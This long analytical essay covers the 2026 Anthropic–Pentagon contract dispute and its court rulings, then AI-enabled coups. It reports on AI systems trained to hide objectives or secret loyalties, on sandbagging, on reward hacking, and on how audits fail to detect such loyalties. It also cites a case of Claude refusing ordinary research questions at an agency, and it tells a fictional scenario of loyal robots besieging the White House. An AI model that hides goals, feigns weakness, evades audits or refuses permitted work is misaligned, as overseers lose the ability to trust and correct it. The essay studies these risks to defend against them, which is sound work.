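Users and outside researchers got AI companies to reverse some decisions by complaining in public. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to limit a far more powerful actor, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department turned to other suppliers and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. By November 2026 one federal court had ruled the government's actions illegal, while another had let the department keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

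### Two refusals and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out the two disputed uses. Despite these limits, the department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

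In autumn 2025 the department planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that existing surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. If so, some kinds of mass surveillance would be lawful only because lawmakers hadn't foreseen them.

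Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said many of the department's other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

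Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

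### How little Anthropic controlled

Anthropic had very little power over military operations in practice, although Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over them. Once Claude was running on military systems, the company couldn't see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Its two limits existed only in the contract, so it would have learned of a violation only if somebody told it. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International said killed 156 people. He said such a use would not have violated Anthropic's limits.

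The government had a better argument about exceptions. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. It is unreasonable to expect a commander to wait for a software supplier's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage terms, but the power to grant exceptions during a crisis would still have given its executives an uncomfortable amount of discretion.

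Anthropic had some leverage because the department already relied on Claude. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and nothing suggests that he threatened to cut off its access, so Anthropic's leverage lasted only until the department could replace Claude. In September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

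### The supplier that stepped in

Employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. They argued that the government was relying on each company's fear that another would give in. The letter addressed this coordination problem by showing staff at each company where their counterparts stood. Several hundred people at Google and several dozen at OpenAI signed before the deadline. They were a small minority at both companies, unlike the OpenAI staff who backed Altman in November 2023, and they didn't threaten to stop work.

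OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract and its technical safeguards would prevent mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral critic, since Anthropic had just lost the department's business to OpenAI. OpenAI published only parts of the contract, so outsiders couldn't check who was right.

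Some ChatGPT users responded by leaving. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled on 28 February from the day before, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. Sensor Tower's estimate came from measured data, but it covers only a one-day change and doesn't show how many paying subscribers left for good. Organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed that more than a million people had taken part. That figure is much weaker evidence, because nobody independent had verified it and it included people who had only signed up or shared the campaign's messages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so even a million departures would have been about one in 800.

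Within days Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added wording that more explicitly ruled out domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycott, the letter and criticism from OpenAI's staff probably all contributed to this. But OpenAI did not withdraw, so the department still had a supplier that accepted its main demand.

OpenAI was in much the same position as the first merchant to break a guild's embargo, who stood to gain the most from returning. The department didn't depend on OpenAI alone, since it had already arranged to use models from Google and Musk's xAI on GenAI.mil. Bruges still had to settle with the Hanseatic League after Kampen's defection, presumably because one town could not replace the League's trade. But any of these three companies could offer the department an advanced model.

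The AI companies also had no guild that could expel OpenAI for making its agreement, and a formal pact among competitors to refuse a customer might have broken competition law. The only organised boycott with real force came from the government. Hegseth banned every military contractor from commercial activity with Anthropic, even in business unrelated to defence. Lin called this a secondary boycott, and the government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for it.

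### Fifteen briefs to one

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws that are challenged in different courts. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists 15 briefs from outsiders supporting Anthropic in April, at the main stage of the Washington case, and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters there included 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, former national security officials, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The brief supporting the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

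These briefs are evidence of broad concern, but they seem to have had little influence on the results. Anthropic lost in Washington despite having 15 times as many supporting briefs. In California, Lin cited a brief from 38 people working in AI, who said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks, but she used it to support a point that the government did not dispute. Anthropic's own technical evidence mattered more. Michael had claimed that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and the government abandoned that claim after Anthropic explained how the military's copies of Claude worked.

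### Two courts, two answers

On 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation before her. On 27 August she ruled that all three were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. That designation was based on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage military systems. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on its contract terms.

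The appeals court in Washington was more deferential to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Clearinghouse's summary of the case, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

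The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority concluded that the government didn't have to show hostile intent, only that Hegseth could reasonably fear the model might fail to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin's order, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

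| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

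The difference between the laws explains most of the disagreement, but not why the courts described the government's motives so differently. Lin has the stronger evidence on this point. Anthropic had kept the two limits for two years, and no one at the department had recorded a supply chain concern in that time. Michael's memo justifying the designation cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. The refusal clearly mattered too, since there would have been no dispute without it, but the memo makes it very likely that public criticism also played a part.

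Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases were chosen because they ended in reversal, so they are weak evidence for the forecast.

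The courts have protected Anthropic from the broadest penalties. The company expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 without the injunction, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it because they were worried about being associated with it. Instead, it raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest share listing ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win in court. But even Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier, so no court could make the department accept Anthropic's two limits.

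### Who should set the limits

Anthropic holds that it may decline to sell its models for uses it considers dangerous. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A manufacturer that knows its product will fail under certain conditions has good reason not to sell it for use in those conditions, even to an elected government. The people who train a model may also know more about how it fails than the officers who will use it.

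Hegseth replied that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the future of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. If every supplier did this, a soldier might have to know several companies' policies before relying on a system.

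These positions conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. Thayer's argument is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, which Amodei offered to make easier, but a poor reason to order the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude or to tell contractors to cut off unrelated business with Anthropic. The democratic objection would be much stronger if the military couldn't replace a company's model, because the company's refusal would then limit the government in practice. The department had alternatives to Claude, which made Anthropic's refusal easier to defend but also meant that it did little to restrain the government.

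Accounts differ on what Anthropic refused. On 20 November Michael said its terms prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The court record describes only the two narrower limits, on which Michael had been exchanging contract drafts with Amodei. His account makes the company look much more obstructive than the record does.

The department's general fear of hidden changes was more reasonable than its case against Anthropic. Its lawyers eventually argued that a supplier could secretly train its own moral and political judgements into a future model. Lin pointed out that the department tests every new version before using it and had found no sign of sabotage. But testing might miss a well-hidden change, and such changes are possible, since Anthropic itself had placed hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, a commercial model.

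A company that restrains a government in this way itself holds concentrated control over powerful AI. A few executives chose Anthropic's two limits, decided that offensive cyber operations were acceptable, and could change their minds without asking anyone outside the company. Anthropic also has new shareholders, who may want a large customer back. On the day Michael renewed his criticism on television, its shares traded at around $88 before the market opened, down from a close of $97 the day before. The shares had already been falling since their debut, so he may not have caused much of the decline, but his criticism reminded investors what the dispute could cost.

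Congress could settle much of the argument by banning the two uses. Elected legislators would then have set the limits, and a rival supplier couldn't undercut them by offering less restrictive terms. Someone would still need to check whether the military was obeying the law, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the company supplying the model may not be able to see how the military uses it.

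## If AI replaces the people whose cooperation power depends on

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other companies offered it similar models. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, civil servants and engineers, a leader might likewise be able to do without most people. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that in the most extreme case, a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. The merchants who boycotted Bruges and the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in November 2023 had leverage because somebody needed them, but in this scenario nobody would need people like them.

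### Obedience, secret loyalty and exclusive access

In its April 2025 report, Forethought considers AI systems far more capable than those available at the time. These systems would surpass top human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and some would control robots that could replace soldiers.

AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might openly obey a single leader. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because AI in an army or a civil service would attract a lot of scrutiny. But a head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask that military systems follow his orders. In one example, designers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first when the two conflict. A government that feared a war might deploy the robots with that question unresolved.

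AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone, most likely an executive at the company that built them. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed, because the technical work was extensive. But if an executive had obedient AI systems do that work instead of human engineers, there would be no colleagues to notice. Those systems could then pass the loyalty on to each new generation, so it might be several generations old by the time an army tested the systems it was buying.

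Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and a lead of a few months would matter much more if AI accelerated research. Executives might demand unrestricted access, citing productivity, and heads of state might do the same, citing national security. They could use that access to hack into military systems, secretly build weapons or outmanoeuvre their opponents in ordinary politics.

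Forethought combines these dangers in a fictional story about Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised US government AI project in 2030. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them make all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing because the project's abilities have outgrown everyone else's. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

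In less dramatic versions, which don't need robots, a president could replace officials with loyal AI systems and use them to enforce laws selectively against opponents or to run an electoral commission. Human officials can delay or refuse such orders, or tell a journalist about them.

### What soldiers expect of one another

Coup plotters have so far needed soldiers. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how plotters get soldiers' support, drawing on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to Lawfare, Singh found that 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and half of those in Asia had at least one coup attempt in that period.

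Singh treats a coup as a coordination game. He rejects the common views of coups as battles that the stronger side wins or elections that the more popular side wins. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz explains that soldiers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

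Some invented numbers illustrate how strong this effect can be. Suppose an officer prefers the government. Being on the winning side is worth 10 to him if the government survives and 8 if the coup succeeds, and being on the losing side is worth nothing. If he thinks the coup's chance of success is p, joining it is worth 8p and opposing it is worth 10(1 − p). He does better by joining if p exceeds 10/18, or about 56 per cent. An officer with the opposite preference would join above about 44 per cent. Although the two disagree about who should govern, both will join a coup they think has a 60 per cent chance of success, and neither will join one they think has a 40 per cent chance.

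This helps explain why plotters so often head for the radio station, where they can tell every soldier at once that the coup is succeeding. It also helps explain why coups are rarely bloody, since officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. Singh's argument draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, according to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*. John Schulman used the same idea to explain the value of the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*.

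Rabinowitz doubts that information matters as much as Singh thinks. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster and CNN Turk, and their coup still failed. She also suggests that plotters may have trouble making a convincing case because the government is popular, in which case popularity would be the deeper cause. Even if she is right, plotters still need cooperation. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though all the high-level officers supported it.

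Automation could help coup plotters long before an army consisted entirely of machines. Suppose they need 60 of the 100 units around a capital. If people command every unit, the plotters must win over 60 commanders. If 50 units are machines that obey the plotters, they need to win over only 10 of the other 50 commanders. Officers who know this will think the coup more likely to succeed, so some who would have opposed it will join. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

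### Testing the argument

The argument about leverage has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Seizing and keeping power has required the cooperation of many people.
2. Those people could refuse.
3. AI systems may become able to do their work, and may not refuse.
4. Networks that rely on withholding labour would then lose their leverage.

The first premise is broadly true, but rulers have varied in whose cooperation they needed. Governments funded by oil or minerals rather than taxes on citizens often become less accountable to their citizens. Forethought expects something similar if governments can get most of their revenue from AI companies. Citizens of a rich oil state may therefore already have lost some of the leverage that the argument says people elsewhere would lose.

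The second premise is also true, although the possibility of refusal has been an unreliable check. Singh argues that soldiers may carry out a coup they dislike because they expect everyone else to. People can also refuse in order to help a leader, as OpenAI's staff did when they forced the board to take Altman back.

The third premise makes claims about both AI's ability and its obedience. AI companies offer an early test of ability, since they have the best systems and strong reasons to use them. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that AI already does a good deal of the work there. But a company can double the speed of its research and still need nearly all its researchers. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack still considered a human researcher's judgement much better than their AI agents'. Replacing soldiers would also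 require robots far better than today's.

The people who train AI largely decide whether it would obey. Companies can train systems to refuse illegal orders, and many people will want them to. The premise is that AI *may* not refuse, which is hard to dispute, but the conclusion follows only if systems actually obey.

The conclusion is also too simple about timing. While AI is taking over most of a company's work, the few people the company still needs may gain leverage, just as each trader in the guild model had leverage when there were only a few traders. Ten indispensable engineers could also agree on a joint demand far more easily than a thousand. However, the company's leaders would choose which ten to keep, and could afford to pay them extremely well.

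### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose their leverage even if nobody tried to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If institutions replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, they have less reason to respond to what people want, even though each replacement could be legal and sensible on its own.

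*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a similar process in which AI systems run by a few giant companies absorb much of social and economic life. Those companies might then take over governments or be taken over by them. The essay advocates against building superhuman general-purpose AI, and its claim that such a system would be inherently uncontrollable is far more confident than the evidence allows. The point about concentration doesn't depend on that claim, since obedient systems would leave the same few companies in charge.

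People would have more time to react to a gradual loss of power than to a coup. They would also keep their votes, and a government facing a real election would still have to satisfy them. But they would have trouble agreeing on when to resist. Citizens in Weingast's model need a standard for recognising a violation. Almost everyone would see a robot army around a parliament as a violation, but most would not see yet another office replacing its clerks with AI as one.

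### Systems that refuse

Forethought wants companies to train AI systems to follow the law, and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, get around a company's security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. Anthropic has published a rule of this kind in Claude's constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes a passage that tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

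If this training worked, AI systems could be a better check than soldiers. A soldier who wants to refuse has to guess whether the others will, but a thousand copies of the same model wouldn't have to guess if each refused regardless of the rest. However, the copies would also share the same faults, so a leader who found a justification that one copy accepted could use it on all of them, whereas a human army usually contains somebody who isn't convinced.

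The company also decides what its systems will refuse. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution doesn't address who is in charge of changing it or who must approve a change. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* adds that the document is in practice a training tool that doesn't bind Anthropic or make it legally liable. An executive planning to seize power could presumably start by rewriting the rules on what the systems refuse.

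Even a sincere company would struggle to say what its systems should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. Forethought considers three answers and finds a danger in each. If the systems followed the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, that person would have too much power. Deferring completely to a committee would let the committee stage a coup. Systems that interpreted the text for themselves might act on a loophole nobody had noticed. Forethought's main advice is to search for as many strange cases as possible beforehand and test the systems on them. It also suggests simpler safeguards, such as a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, and off switches that don't depend on the AI's judgement.

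Armed forces may not want AI systems that can refuse orders. The appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts partly because Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation. A system that refuses illegal orders could still meet the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses, but it might sometimes misjudge the law. A supplier now has reason to worry that its largest military customer would treat any refusal as a defect.

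### More users and more suppliers

Wide access to a powerful AI system would prevent any one person from having exclusive use of it. One objection is that wide access also spreads dangerous capabilities to terrorists and hostile states. Forethought accepts this and proposes different rules for different capabilities.

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy and persuasion | The public where possible; otherwise company staff, auditors and all political parties, among others |
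| Hacking | At first, only people securing critical systems, under close monitoring |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and evaluation bodies |
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |

This is a good answer for strategic advice, which helps all sides in politics and is less likely to cause a catastrophe. It is less convincing for hacking, because people who look for weaknesses to repair will also find weaknesses to exploit. Shared access could also be unequal in practice. An executive who can run a million copies of a model has more capability than an auditor who can run ten.

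Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent developers, so that a secret loyalty in one developer's systems can't compromise the whole force. The developers' systems could also monitor one another. This works only if the developers are truly independent. If two manufacturers used the same company's AI to design their drones, that company's secret loyalty could end up in both.

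Having several suppliers protects a government from a company's leaders, but it also makes any one company less able to restrain the government. Forethought had put some hope in contracts because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. But the Pentagon didn't need to change Anthropic's terms, since it could buy elsewhere.

Laws that applied to every supplier would avoid this problem. Forethought recommends rules that bar government AI from serving partisan interests and prevent any one person from directing enough military systems to stage a coup. Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons might need approval from several senior officials, and a court might be able to veto them. Such rules would be most valuable against a head of state, who is also best placed to weaken them. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but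 still expects them to help, partly because some leaders might consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Rules against secret loyalties are of little use if nobody can detect them. In a blind experiment at Anthropic in 2025, one group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, and four other teams tried to discover it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means pursuing whatever earns a high score in training rather than what the trainers intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. This result is encouraging, but the teams knew they were taking part in an auditing game, and the experiment did not test whether they could detect loyalty to a particular person.

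Later tests have been less encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One was to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only chat with a model, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to complete. Its success rate averaged 22 per cent on the models with the most demanding training.

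Even these figures may overstate the agent's ability, because it could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. A board could not do much with an auditor's finding that its model had one of ten possible hidden objectives. But the agent used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might do better.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Auditors using a fixed set of prompts detected the loyalty only if they already knew which politician the models favoured, and even then most attempts failed. Checking the training data worked better, because another AI system could flag some of the suspicious examples. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might be able to disguise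 such examples.

A secretly loyal model could also pretend to be less capable than it was. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners. Testers had 160 hours of work to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities. They judged only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. When they could also train the models, they got two right. Further training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the models that were hiding abilities, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. Companies may therefore be able to remove this kind of deception without knowing whether it was there. With only five models and one team of testers, the test can't establish how often auditors would fail in general.

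For outsiders, the kind of access may matter more than the amount. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for examining a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best ways of prompting it. Training data and permission to train the model were more useful in the other two tests. Ordinary customers, such as a hospital or a newspaper testing a chatbot through its public interface, have neither, so they have little chance of finding a well-hidden loyalty. Embedded evaluators have a better chance because OpenAI has promised them some training data. But a company's leaders would have a strong reason to leave out any incriminating data, and evaluators could not easily tell that it was missing.

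Forethought wants auditors to see the training code, the code that generated the training data and the full history of changes to both. Employees could help by confirming that the records are complete, if people still do some of the work.

Lamerton and Roger point out that auditors can test a model for loyalty to one candidate after another, but that testing every possible person in every possible circumstance would be impractical. If control is concentrated, so that only a handful of people could have directed the model's training, auditors can start with them. But the auditors would still have to guess the circumstances in which the model acts on its loyalty.

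### Acting first

Fear of a coup could become a reason to seize control. Reeves makes his systems loyal to himself because he fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. A real executive and a president might reason the same way about each other. Each would see his own precautions as defensive and the other's as preparation for an attack. Aguirre observes that every participant in the race believes it would be the best steward of the power AI brings.

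Governments could also use the danger of a corporate coup to justify taking over the companies. A single national project might improve security and reduce the pressure to race. But Forethought thinks such a project would raise the risk of a coup, because no comparable outside project could check its systems and the armed forces would depend on one supplier. It advises against centralisation unless other risks make it necessary, but a government would have wide discretion to decide that they do.

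Forethought hopes that powerful people will agree to restrain one another while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. Leaders who might lose the race have good reason to agree, but one who is sure of winning will not be persuaded, so any agreement would have to come before anyone had a large lead. It would also help if companies were open about what their systems can do, since people are more likely to strike first when they can only guess how far ahead a rival is.

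### Outsiders with AI of their own

AI could also strengthen the people who check a controlling actor. Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat a blind test once they know the answer, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues could run their agent thousands of times. AI also let the investigators of the Hugging Face attack cover far more material than they could have read themselves. A small nonprofit with good AI systems might one day examine a company's records as thoroughly as a large regulator.

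But AI investigators make mistakes. In AuditBench, the agent often had the evidence it needed and misread it, or didn't use the tool that would have provided it. More capable systems may make fewer of these mistakes, although the controlling actor will probably have better systems than outsiders do. An outsider may also have to rent its AI from the company it is investigating. If that company's models had a secret loyalty, they could deliberately ignore the evidence, so auditors would be wise to use a competitor's models.

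Forethought suggests that companies configure their AI systems to alert independent outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup. Such a system would have no career or equity to lose by reporting. It might raise false alarms, though, and an executive who controlled its training could remove the feature.

### Leverage that doesn't depend on labour

Courts do not depend on withholding labour, so a judge could still block an illegal order or award damages if an AI company had no employees. But somebody has to carry out the ruling. When Judge Lin blocked the government's actions against Anthropic, officials had to comply. If AI systems replaced those officials, her order would work only if the systems followed a court's ruling over the president's instructions. Forethought fears that designers will leave this and other conflicts unsettled.

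Physical inputs could give outsiders more direct leverage. AI needs chips, electricity and data centres, and only a few companies make the specialised chips. Aguirre proposes limits on computing power that governments would enforce through these suppliers and security features built into the chips. A chip embargo would work more slowly than the German towns' embargo of Norway. Norway needed grain every year, but an AI company can keep using the chips it has, so an embargo would mainly stop it from expanding. A government that controlled the chip supply could also use it to protect a favoured company. Automated factories might eventually weaken the suppliers' leverage.

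Rival AI developers can check one another as long as none is far ahead. They can supply outsiders with independent systems, test one another's models and give a government an alternative to a company it distrusts. They are less useful as checks when they compete for the favour of the same controlling actor, as OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon showed. If AI starts speeding up its own development, the leading company could also get so far ahead that its rivals' systems could no longer detect what it had hidden.

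Control of training matters most because it determines whether the systems that replace people will obey a court, report a crime or serve one person. Forethought recommends dividing the work among separate human teams, having several people review every code change, and keeping both arrangements after AI can do all the work. Team members would then have leverage because the company would need their approval, even if it no longer needed their labour.

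The requirement would not much constrain an executive who could abolish it or appoint all the reviewers. It would have to be enforceable by someone outside the executive's control, such as a regulator or a board whose members the executive could not remove. Employees are most likely to win such a requirement while the company still needs them to build its models.
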